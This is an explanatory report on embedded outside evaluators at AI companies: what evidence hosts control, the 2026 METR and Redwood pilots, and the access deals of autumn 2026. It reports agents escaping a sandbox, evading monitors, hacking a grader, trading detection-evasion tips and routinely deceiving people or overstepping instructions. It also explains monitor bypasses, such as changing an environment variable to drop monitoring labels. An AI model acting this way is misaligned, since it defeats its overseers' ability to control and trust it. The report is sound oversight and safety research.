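# Embedded outside monitoring of AI systems when the host controls access and information

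## What embedded monitoring is and why the host's control matters

Embedded monitoring means placing outside observers inside an organisation that runs an AI system, to check how people there use the system and whether the organisation keeps to the limits it has announced. This organisation, called the host, may be an AI company, a customer running a model it has bought or downloaded, a ministry or a military. Embedded observers work on the host's premises, or remotely with the kind of access its staff have, but belong to another organisation.

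An embedded assessment is an evaluation that embedded outside observers carry out, either for a fixed period or continuously. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, use the term for arrangements that give independent evaluators access to an AI developer's internal systems, staff and documents, comparable to the access of employees who do similar risk work. This is usually called "employee-level access", a phrase that doesn't specify which employees are meant. In the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than a hundred researchers and heads of organisations asked for evaluators to have parity with the senior staff who carry out comparable risk assessments: the same systems, data, tools and physical spaces, and candid one-to-one conversations with relevant employees. They allowed an exception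 for sensitive data belonging to the host's customers and other third parties.

Inspectors have long worked on site at nuclear plants, banks, meat plants and drug factories. Charnock and colleagues cite US federal statutes and regulations behind several of these inspection regimes. Embedded assessments of AI are still voluntary, so the host can stop inviting observers.

In most outside evaluations of advanced AI, a company has instead given evaluators a connection to a model, usually through an API (application programming interface, the channel by which one program sends requests to another). The evaluators send prompts and study the answers. Companies have even given them access to unreleased models and versions without the usual safeguards. This kind of testing is a reasonable way to find out what a model can do.

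Evaluators who test a model through an API see only their own exchanges with it, so they learn little about how anyone else uses it. They cannot see which tasks a company's researchers give to AI agents (models that carry out long pieces of work on their own), what permissions those agents have, how much of the agents' activity the company's monitors cover, or whether a person reads the alerts. The company could build a replica of its internal systems for remote testers, but the real systems change constantly, and Charnock and colleagues point out that it may be hard to verify that the replica matches them. They also argue that on-site work can be safer for the host, since evaluators use company-managed devices in secure rooms and no access credentials have to cross the internet.

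### Who holds the records

To check how people use an AI system, an observer needs the prompts, the outputs, and the log of what an agent did. Who holds these records depends on where the model runs.

The supplier of a public AI service, such as a chatbot, controls the computers the model runs on and keeps the records. It also runs the safety stack, meaning the classifiers, filters and other safeguards around the model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, for example, describes classifiers that run over the inputs and outputs of the company's released models in real time to block prohibited cyber activity. But users keep their own conversations, so outsiders have at least a little evidence to check the supplier's account against.

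Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making an AI system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. The AI company is then developer, operator and user at once, and it holds every record. Stix and colleagues acknowledge a significant information gap about how companies deploy AI internally and treat it as a governance problem in its own right. Even the host may have incomplete information. Anthropic, for example, describes extending its monitoring to "most" other forms of internal agent use.

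On 10 August 2026, US Representative Greg Casar wrote to Anthropic about several cybersecurity incidents involving its models and asked for the logs. Anthropic replied two weeks later without them. In a second letter, on 2 September, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient. The letter noted that the reply did not address how many times in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised container. Casar had to rely on Anthropic for that number because nobody outside the company could supply it.

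A customer may also run a model on its own servers, either by downloading a published model or by licensing a private copy. The customer is then the host, and it holds any records that are kept. The supplier sees only what the customer chooses to send back, and may be unable to tell whether its safety stack is still switched on. It has to rely mostly on contracts and persuasion. Anthropic faced a milder version of this problem when its models caused incidents in environments run by other organisations. It responded by asking all outside testers who receive unreleased models with weakened cyber protections to commit to a list of good practices.

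On a classified network, the host is a ministry, an intelligence agency or a military. Such networks are commonly air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to outside networks, and the usage records stay inside. Charnock and colleagues note that in US facilities accredited for sensitive compartmented information, visitors surrender their personal electronic devices, and cleared staff escort anyone without a clearance at all times. Classified deployments are harder to check than other deployments because an observer needs a security clearance to see the records, and the duties that come with the clearance forbid telling the public what they contain. Outsiders cannot test the system remotely instead, because no interface open to them reaches the network.

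### Evidence that passes through the host

In all four settings, the observer's evidence passes through the party being observed. The host decides what its systems log, retrieves the logs an observer requests, chooses which employees may talk, and often reviews the report before anyone else reads it. A clean report may mean that the host behaves well or that it showed the observer the places where it does, and a reader cannot easily tell which.

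Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show that reviewers depend on the company for information. In October 2025, before any embedding had begun, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an organisation that evaluates AI models for severe risks, examined Anthropic's argument that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of sabotage. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts of the risk report. METR had more evidence for its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on a report that Anthropic issued in February 2026. That review drew on, among other things, five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. This is much more than most outsiders get, but all of those items came through Anthropic.

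Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has conceded of his company's publications, which run to hundreds of pages, that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes that line from a long essay and reasonably concludes that the length of a disclosure doesn't show how complete it is.

A host can fail to share information without acting in bad faith. According to Charnock and colleagues, some of the incidents that Anthropic reported in 2026 initially went undetected, and a company cannot share what it has not noticed. A company can also withhold what it does know. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reports that OpenAI had kept quiet about an episode in which its agents took over a German programming wiki, made more than 15,000 edits, and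 used it to exchange tips on evading restrictions and detection. Researchers discovered the episode, but they had the advantage that the wiki was someone else's website. If the agents had used a server inside OpenAI, outsiders would have had much less to find.

Hosts also have good reasons for wanting control. Observers on site overhear conversations and see systems unrelated to their assessment, and staff may informally tell them things that management has never heard. Some of this information would help a competitor or an attacker. The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum letter accept this and would let the host redact material before publication, for a limited time, to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. Any workable arrangement therefore leaves the host some control, and can at most make that control difficult to misuse and give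 observers some means of noticing misuse.

Putting people on site helps with the second of these. Charnock and colleagues argue that embedded evaluators are better able to spot omissions and inconsistencies because they can compare what the host tells them with what they see in practice. This is plausible, but when they wrote, the experience behind it was limited to two short engagements.

### The first pilots and the September 2026 pledges

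In March 2026, METR ran a small pilot that was the first embedded assessment at an AI company. One of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking some of the systems that monitor the company's internal agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

The second engagement followed an accident. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models internally in a sandbox, an environment meant to keep them off the open internet. The models exploited a vulnerability to escape the sandbox, evaded OpenAI's internal monitoring, and compromised the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and tried to hack into the "grader", the program that scored their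 performance. Nobody was hurt and, by his account, the economic damage was minimal, but he worried that a more capable swarm with the same inclinations could cause a catastrophe. Amodei runs Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, but he did not treat the incident as one company's failure. Anthropic soon disclosed three cases in which its own models had reached the internet through misconfigured test environments and gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. A similar report about a Meta model came in August.

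The failures at OpenAI were failures of containment and monitoring, which an evaluator with only API access cannot see. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, sent people to OpenAI's offices for six days to investigate what the agents had done. Being there helped somewhat, because the investigators could ask how OpenAI had put together the datasets they were reading, and they asked for a more comprehensive set of transcripts when the ones they had turned out to have limitations. But OpenAI still controlled their access. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators could not query the model involved or get direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. There was also so much material that they had to leave substantial parts of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

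Both pledges came on 12 September 2026. Amodei made his in his essay, which sets out a plan for slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. In the plan's first step, every leading AI company would give a team of embedded third-party evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of models (roughly, whether they pursue the aims their developers intend) during and after training. Unlike the later steps, this one did not depend on other companies or governments, and Amodei wrote that "Anthropic is unilaterally committing to this step now."

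Under the terms he attached, evaluators would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and could publish their findings without the company's editorial control, Nolan reports. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, adds that they would get desks, badges and company laptops. Anthropic could redact material that was security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. A cautious lawyer could interpret "commercially sensitive" in particular very broadly.

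Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on X, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." He called independent evaluators with employee-like access a great idea, said that OpenAI would do the same, and promised more detail soon. Constantin reports no further terms, such as how long evaluators would stay, what they could publish or what OpenAI could redact. "The same" could mean everything in Amodei's essay, which would be a large commitment, or only employee-like access, with the rest left to negotiation. Charnock and colleagues credit both men with a commitment but attribute an ongoing arrangement only to Amodei.

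Other executives, including Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, signalled support without pledging as much. The AI Evaluator Forum published its letter six days after the pledges, while the terms were still open. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations and presented them as meeting its commitments under a White House accord. Researchers interviewed for NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) thought the access was much narrower than Altman had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the agreements but judged that they did not meet the September pledge.

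## What observers can learn about how a system is used

Observers usually arrive worried that people use the model for something the host has ruled out, or that agents act with nobody watching. These worries are too vague to check until the observer names the system, the people or agents involved, the act and the period. The observer then has to ask what trace the act would have left. If it would have left none, no amount of access will show whether it happened, and it is better to know that before the visit.

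### Turning a worry into a checkable claim

One counterexample refutes the claim "no one used the model for X", but a search that finds none supports the claim only as far as the search reached. That depends on coverage, the share of the system's activity that anyone records or monitors, and on sensitivity, the chance that a reviewer or automated monitor recognises a violation it sees. A checkable but much weaker version might be: "In the logged traffic of these two deployments from March to May, reviewers who recognise most cases of X found none." X also needs a definition that covers borderline cases. A ban on "surveillance", for instance, has to specify whether matching names across two public lists counts.

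A claim that all agent activity is monitored depends on what counts as agent activity. OpenAI reported that less than 0.1% of traffic fell outside its monitoring. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the unmonitored traffic was mainly in bespoke or local set-ups, and the monitor received the full conversation history in "standard internal coding deployments". Other kinds of activity may not be covered, and Charnock and colleagues point out that OpenAI's monitors did not run on the cybersecurity evaluations that led to the Hugging Face incident. An observer should therefore ask for a separate figure for each type of deployment, including evaluations and training runs.

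AI companies mostly monitor their internal agents offline: an AI monitor reads transcripts after the agent has acted, flags the suspicious ones, and passes them through further filters to human reviewers. These filters make a claim such as "flags reach a human within a day" harder to check than it looks. Companies test the pipeline with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain the kind of harmful action a misaligned model might take. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, breaks the claim into measurable parts: the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the time between an attack and its detection. Anthropic has published how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how many of the flagged transcripts get through the later filters. OpenAI's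 *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers before the human response, and a case could presumably stop at any of them.

The parties also have to agree on when the time limit starts. If a monitor takes two days to read a transcript and a person looks at the flag an hour later, the host has met a one-day limit that starts at the flag but missed one that starts at the act.

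Other claims call for other evidence:

| Claim | Where to look first | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| No one used the model for X | Usage records, searched with an agreed definition of X | Unlogged use; purposes that the prompt does not reveal |
| All agent activity is monitored | Live systems, with a figure for each type of deployment | Whether the monitors recognise what they read |
| Flags reach a human within a day | Test cases sent through the live pipeline; time stamps on past alerts | Violations that no monitor flagged |
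| Agents have only the access their tasks need | Permission settings and the history of changes to them | Access that an agent could gain through an unknown flaw |
| The host has disclosed every serious incident | Internal incident logs; interviews with staff who handle alerts | Incidents that nobody noticed |
| Customers rarely use the model for X | Aggregate usage statistics | Customers outside the sample; very rare uses |

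### Live infrastructure

Observers with access to live infrastructure can send traffic through the host's monitors, read the code and configuration behind them, and test the restrictions on agents. This access is the best way to check claims about safeguards, because observers do not have to rely on anyone's description of the system.

METR's three-week pilot at Anthropic in March 2026 found that Anthropic's monitoring missed some internal agent traffic and did not reliably recognise harmful behaviour in the traffic it covered. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR called one flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so remote testers would probably not have found it. The pilot apparently did not examine what happened after a monitor raised a flag.

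According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the researcher, who was standing in for an AI model, needed only modest effort to disable or fool the monitors. But the researcher planned in private. If the monitors had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming, they would have caught the attempt almost immediately, and METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same. That conclusion may not hold for future models, because it assumes that models plan in text that monitors can read. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI's Astra model is substantially better than GPT-5.6 at completing tasks without written reasoning, and better at controlling what it writes when it does reason in writing.

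The exercise at OpenAI was larger, and separate from the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes how one employee each from METR and Redwood Research tested the monitoring of OpenAI's internal agents from 21 July to 11 August 2026. They had access to the internal codebase, the monitors' prompts and configuration, and internal documentation, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. OpenAI's researchers and security staff received a 61-page report, and the public received a short summary. The testers found that some of OpenAI's internal agent traffic was not eligible for monitoring, and that agents could in principle have kept some of their actions from being monitored.

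The share of traffic eligible for monitoring depends on which traffic is counted. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports that 99.2% of internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was eligible. For agents that reached the models through the Responses API, a more general programming interface, METR estimated 75% to 94%, with substantial uncertainty in both directions. That estimate covered only models at least as strong as GPT-5.5, which are the ones an observer would most want monitored. A company that quoted only the Codex figure would be accurate but could mislead readers about its overall coverage. Eligibility also does not guarantee detection, because a monitor still has to recognise a problem in the traffic it reads.

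A live test covers the system as it stands on the day. Rein and Kaufman's exercise covered OpenAI's monitoring as it existed on and before 21 July, and left out changes already in progress. OpenAI has since said that it patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR has not evaluated that statement, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). The host can change the configuration before the observers arrive and again after they leave. It can also label the observers' traffic so that staff can filter out false alerts, as Charnock and colleagues suggest. This is sensible for most tests, but it would spoil a test of how quickly reviewers respond. Testing a monitor also reveals very little about what people have been using the model for, however good the access.

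### Usage records

Observers depend on the host's logs to learn how a system is used. A good log lets an observer reconstruct which account made a request, when, what the model answered, and which tools an agent then used. Ideally it also includes the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. Charnock and colleagues cite an experiment by METR in which access to this reasoning raised monitors' average catch rate from 52% to 80%. An observer who receives transcripts without this reasoning has weaker evidence and should ask why it is missing.

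Even a complete log shows only which account was used, not who used it. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes misuse in which attackers had stolen business customers' credentials, so the logs would have linked the activity to the wrong people. Purpose is even harder to determine, because a request to rank shipping routes by traffic looks much the same from a freight company as from a navy planning a blockade.

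The host also decides how long to keep its logs. Some customers have zero data retention contracts, under which the host keeps nothing. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a compromise developed with more than 100 customers, in which the data needed to detect misuse is stored in cloud infrastructure that the customer controls. Until the new system is ready, eligible customers get zero data retention on Fable 5 and 5.1, two of Anthropic's most capable models. The customers' privacy concerns are reasonable, but under the new system an observer stationed at Anthropic may have to ask each customer for its records.

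Records can also be incomplete or contain false entries, as the investigators of the Hugging Face incident discovered, so an event may have happened even if a search of the logs finds no trace of it.

### Staff

Employees know things that nobody has written down, such as which alerts everyone ignores, which rules people follow only when an auditor is due, and where they think the gaps are. An observer can ask them to demonstrate a procedure instead of describing it, and can sit in on the meetings where they decide how to respond to an incident.

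Staff are becoming less able to tell observers what AI agents do. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. An engineer who says in good faith that the agents stay within their instructions may have read only a small part of their output.

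In support of its monitoring, OpenAI reported that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. GovAI objects that outsiders can learn little from this result if employees notice only the obvious cases. The figures from Anthropic make it seem likely that they do.

The host can influence this channel by choosing who is available and who else is in the room. Even without instructions, employees may censor themselves or move a sensitive discussion to where observers cannot read it.

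### Documents

The easiest evidence for a host to hand over is its own test results, incident reports, safety arguments and policies. These documents are most useful for checking the reasoning behind a claim. A reported catch rate of 80% is much weaker evidence if the test used weak attacks or skipped part of the pipeline, and observers can often learn this from the internal write-up. Hosts can also admit weaknesses in these documents. Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's acknowledgement that it has not extensively evaluated the summarising and human-review stages of its monitoring, and that it occasionally updates filters without measuring how many harmful transcripts the new ones miss.

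Someone who writes a document describing practice knows that others will read it. The host can also revise the document, sometimes during the review, so an observer who doesn't specify which version it reviewed can end up vouching for text that has since been replaced. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's sabotage risk report for its Claude Opus 4.6 model, received an unredacted version dated 11 February and another dated 3 March, and expected Anthropic to bring the public version into line with the later one. METR reviewed the two versions separately and described the differences between its reviews in an appendix.

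Another weakness of incident reports is that the host decides what counts as an incident worth reporting. In September 2026 OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of unexpected or concerning model behaviour from the previous six months. The reports are welcome, but readers cannot tell how many other cases OpenAI considered. An embedded observer with access to the internal log could at least compare it with the published reports.

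Legal reporting duties do not yet fill this gap. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, note that California's law on advanced AI models, SB 53, requires confidential summaries of the risks of internal use but not the evaluation data behind them, and does not provide for independent verification. Regulators also cannot compare the company's account with users' complaints or press reports, as they can for a public product.

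### Combining the channels: METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) drew on evidence from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. During the assessment, from 16 February to 16 March, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI internally, and how fast capabilities were improving. Much of this information came through a detailed questionnaire METR designed. METR then wrote a private report for each company, followed by a public report on all four once the companies had approved the release of particular non-public facts.

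METR investigated whether the companies' agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that keeps working on its own without any person's permission or knowledge. It sorted the evidence under means, motive and opportunity.

To assess means, METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenge tasks, including one to hack METR's own infrastructure. When progress was easy to verify, agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement and stealth. On motive, METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions in order to finish or appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. On opportunity, the companies' monitoring had caught many real instances of harmful behaviour,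 but its quality varied and it could be disabled or fooled.

METR concluded that internal agents plausibly could have started a small rogue deployment. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, so the finding is best read as describing early 2026.

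The evidence under "opportunity" is the most relevant to embedded monitoring, but also the most uneven. METR could draw on its own pilot inside Anthropic, but for the other three companies it relied largely on their descriptions of their own monitoring. Any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the release of its information, so readers of a future report produced under the same terms could not be sure that it covered every company that started. METR disclosed these terms and said it had left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment.

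### Aggregate usage statistics

An observer who cannot read individual conversations may still be able to learn what kinds of use are common. Anthropic published a method for this in 2024, in a system called Clio, which works roughly as follows:

1. A language model reads each conversation in a sample and writes a short summary, with instructions to leave out names and other identifying details.
2. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups the summaries whose numbers are close together.
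3. A language model reads summaries from each group and gives the group a title and description, such as "drafting cover letters".
4. The system discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
5. A language model checks the remaining descriptions for private information, and analysts see what is left.

An important advantage of this method is that nobody has to read a user's conversation. But the fourth step removes the rare cases that an observer checking a prohibition needs to find. If three people use a model for something forbidden, their conversations will either fall below the minimum group size or be absorbed into a larger group of mostly innocent ones. The method therefore works well for finding common uses but is nearly useless for establishing that something never happened.

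A second approach is to have a model answer the same questions about every transcript and count the answers. Anthropic (2026) did this for the January 2026 edition of its Economic Index, a recurring study of how people use its models. Claude answered questions about anonymised transcripts from November 2025, including how complex the task was, how much autonomy the user gave Claude, and whether the use was for work, education or personal purposes. This approach can detect rarer uses than clustering can, but only if someone thought to ask about them.

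Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports such a count for requests that violated the company's election policies. Anthropic analysed 250,000 conversations from one week. Elections or voting were the specific subject of about 0.51% of US conversations on Claude.ai, its consumer app, and requests that violated the policies made up about 0.002%. If that is a share of the whole sample, it comes to about five conversations, so misclassifying a few would change the figure considerably. The figure supports the claim that such requests were rare on the consumer app that week, but it would not include a political consultancy's automated requests through the API, even if there were thousands of them.

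Which users a sample leaves out matters more than how large it is. The Economic Index, as Anthropic (2026) described it in January, covers Claude.ai and the company's own API, which mostly serves businesses. PPC Land, a marketing news site, notes that this excludes customers who reach Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud Vertex. Customers with zero data retention leave no stored conversations to sample, and a model on a customer's air-gapped network sends nothing back. A study of customers also isn't designed to describe what a company's own researchers do with unreleased models. Observers tend to worry most about these users. The categories are also so broad that "work" covers both a florist writing an advertisement and an engineer designing a missile.

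The host chooses the sample, writes the questions, sets the minimum group size and decides what to publish. Anthropic gave up some control over the questions in a pilot described in its *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). Three outside research groups designed their own usage studies and analysed the results independently, while Anthropic ran the data collection. Embedded observers could also inspect the collection itself, including the rule for selecting conversations.

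### What happens after the output

All five channels are weakest at the point where the output leaves the system. An agent's log should include actions such as sending an email or changing software, but when a person reads an answer and acts on it, the record normally ends with the answer. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) distinguishes information about how people use AI from information about its effects, and notes that each party, from the cloud provider to the people affected, has access to only some of this information.

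In the June 2026 edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had lacked visibility into Claude's impact outside user sessions and reported first findings from a survey launched in April. A survey is a reasonable way to learn whether people think AI has changed their jobs, but it won't identify users who broke a rule and don't want to disclose it.

Some limits apply to what people do with a system's output, which the system's log may not show. Suppose a supplier forbids the use of its model in selecting military targets. The log may show that an analyst asked for a summary of intelligence about a building. If there is any record of whether a commander relied on that summary when ordering a strike, it will be in the military's own files.

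## Agreeing on access before the observers arrive

The host and observers should agree on access early, while the host still wants the assessment to go ahead. Once the work has started, the host can refuse access with little consequence, and the observers must either continue with less access or leave.

Charnock and colleagues identify seven questions the parties have to settle: which systems and practices the observers examine, how they gather information, how long they stay, when they come, what terms govern their work, what they publish, and to whom they can escalate a serious concern. The first five determine what evidence the observers can collect, while publication and escalation matter mostly after they have collected it.

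Charnock and colleagues recommend that observers be on site continuously, with access equal to that of employees who do similar risk assessments or of senior alignment researchers. Their work should cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls and permissions that restrict those agents, and the alignment of the models. The host should grant access to relevant information by default and give the observers a specific reason whenever it refuses a request.

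### The agreements of autumn 2026

Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closest to this. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), the company had started giving a METR team employee-like access. It explained that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of the information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Outsiders would instead examine this information and publish reasoned conclusions. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, and was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

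*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), an article on a Ukrainian news site, reports that the METR team has six members. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the team as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks.

OpenAI's four agreements, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, followed in November. Apollo Research studies whether models secretly work against their developers, Transluce is a nonprofit lab that studies model behaviour, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes. Several of the agreements concern checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results.

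| Arrangement | Team and period | What the host opens | Notable limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, ongoing from October 2026 | Offices, company laptops, and internal tools roughly on a par with those of the company's own risk-assessment teams | Anthropic can redact certain categories of information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, evaluation results and monitoring systems | "Scoped rules of access", including a list of approved staff |
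| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December 2026 | A handful of models, selected alignment evaluations, past transcripts and safety documentation | No publication of results on internal-only models |
| METR at OpenAI | Two assessments, one of them agreed only provisionally | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first assessment covers a single training run |
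| Goodfire at OpenAI | A group of interpretability researchers | Model internals, to monitor and debug training runs | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

The OpenAI agreements are much narrower than Anthropic's with METR. Transluce, one of the assessors, welcomes access to information that outside evaluators have not generally had, but in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* it describes this access as "not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but have not finalised the details.

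Apollo also settled for less access than it had called for. Seven weeks before its pilot was announced, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued for employee-equivalent access, on the grounds that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Accepting less for a pilot does not contradict that argument, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain publicly the conditions and limitations of its work as an essential part of the deal.

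The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter is a useful standard for judging these arrangements. Its signatories asked for access equal to that of senior staff, meaningfully independent evaluators, several organisations with different expertise, openness about methods and terms, and protection from retaliation. OpenAI does well on the number of organisations and fairly well on openness about terms, since the assessors can describe the conditions they work under, but it falls well short on access. Anthropic does better on access, at least as announced, but had announced employee-like access for only one organisation.

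OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. The first claim somewhat understates existing work. The Forum's letter cites AEF-1, a set of standard terms meant to keep outside evaluations credible, which METR, Transluce and SecureBio had already begun to adopt. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot, which should help readers compare the pilot with other assessments but won't widen Transluce's access.

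The terms of a particular assessment can also differ from those the host announced. In October Anthropic said it could redact only narrow categories of information, but for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. Anyone judging an arrangement should therefore look for the terms of the specific assessment.

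### Scope

Hosts find it easiest to define the scope as a list of systems, because their security teams can then open those systems and nothing else. This works badly when the fault lies between two systems. METR found an obscure flaw of this kind in its pilot at Anthropic. The monitoring covered only traffic that other software had labelled as coming from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. An agent could lose the label by changing one environment variable (a setting that a program reads when it runs), and its traffic would then bypass the monitoring. An observer with access only to the monitor would have seen it working normally on everything it received.

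A safer agreement defines the scope as the claim under test, such as "every consequential action by an internal agent reaches a monitor", and includes a minimum list of systems the observers can access. The host still knows roughly what access it is granting, and the observers can follow the evidence into a system that nobody thought to list.

The areas that Charnock and colleagues recommend are not equally ready for embedded assessment. METR's pilot at Anthropic showed that an embedded assessment of monitoring is practical. As far as Charnock and colleagues know, nobody has yet tried an embedded assessment of the controls that confine agents, and hosts may resist because a sandbox's configuration would be useful to an attacker. Anthropic reports that only some of its internal agents run in sandboxes, so an observer there would want to know which agents do not, and what those agents can reach.

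Observers assessing alignment need access to checkpoints from during training, because warning signs can appear and then fade. While OpenAI was training its o3 model to be more capable, the rate at which the model wrote about being evaluated rose from 2% to over 20%. A model may later learn to leave such reasoning out or to phrase it in harmless-sounding terms. If an agreement covers only the finished model, the observers may miss these signs and not know that they ever appeared.

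A narrow scope can still be good. METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers one training run, but that run is the largest to date, and METR sets its own priorities within it.

Transluce's position is more awkward, because OpenAI has agreed to show it "select" evaluations. Transluce can judge the quality of those it sees, but the selection may omit weak ones. The host could partly remedy this by supplying a complete index and letting the observers choose some entries at random, even if most stay closed. Charnock and colleagues suggest random sampling for training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise. Sampling also limits commercial exposure, since this material is sensitive mainly in bulk.

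Hosts also influence the scope before negotiations begin. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors in September. Knowing what a host considers important is useful, but observers should arrive with their own list. Charnock and colleagues would eventually add the protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and compliance with any future agreement to slow development.

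### Systems, staff and documents

"Access to the monitoring system" could mean permission to read its settings, to send test traffic through it, or to run experiments on the models it watches. The European Central Bank gives its on-site inspectors read-only access to a bank's systems. Read-only access is enough to check a ledger, but to learn whether an AI monitor can be fooled, observers have to try to fool it. Tests on live systems can disrupt real work, so the parties should agree on when tests may run and who can stop them.

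Computing power is easy to forget, but an access agreement should specify how much observers will get, along with any limit on how quickly they can send requests to a model. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood Research had roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to analyse, and the AI-assisted analysis cost about $400,000 in API credits. A small nonprofit with permission to read everything but no budget for analysis would have got through very little of it. OpenAI is paying for Transluce's computing, and Transluce can also use some of its own tools and evaluations on the models.

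Access to staff can include interviews, demonstrations, meetings and internal messages. None of OpenAI's assessors can read its employees' internal Slack messages, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale. She told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Internal messages are among the best evidence of how people work when they are not giving a presentation, but they are hard to share safely because one channel may contain messages about a safety incident, someone's medical leave and the company's product strategy.

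As a compromise between full Slack access and none, the host could open the channels where staff handle alerts and incidents and let observers request others by name. The observers would need a list of channels to do this. A promise of access to "relevant staff and communications" is weak because the host decides what is relevant, and it will probably have to decide in a hurry, when the observers have become interested in something embarrassing to the host.

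Sharing documents such as board minutes and incident reports carries a legal risk that hosts take seriously, because a court may then be able to obtain them more easily. Charnock and colleagues give the example of Capital One, a US bank that a federal court ordered to produce a security consultant's report on a data breach. They suggest that evaluators notify the host of any legal demand for its documents, where the law permits, and seek a protective order to keep sensitive material confidential.

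Preparing documents also takes lawyers' time, and in a short assessment the observers may wait weeks for a file and then have only days to read it. They can avoid some of this delay by telling the host which types of record they need and having it prepare them before the assessment starts.

### Duration and timing

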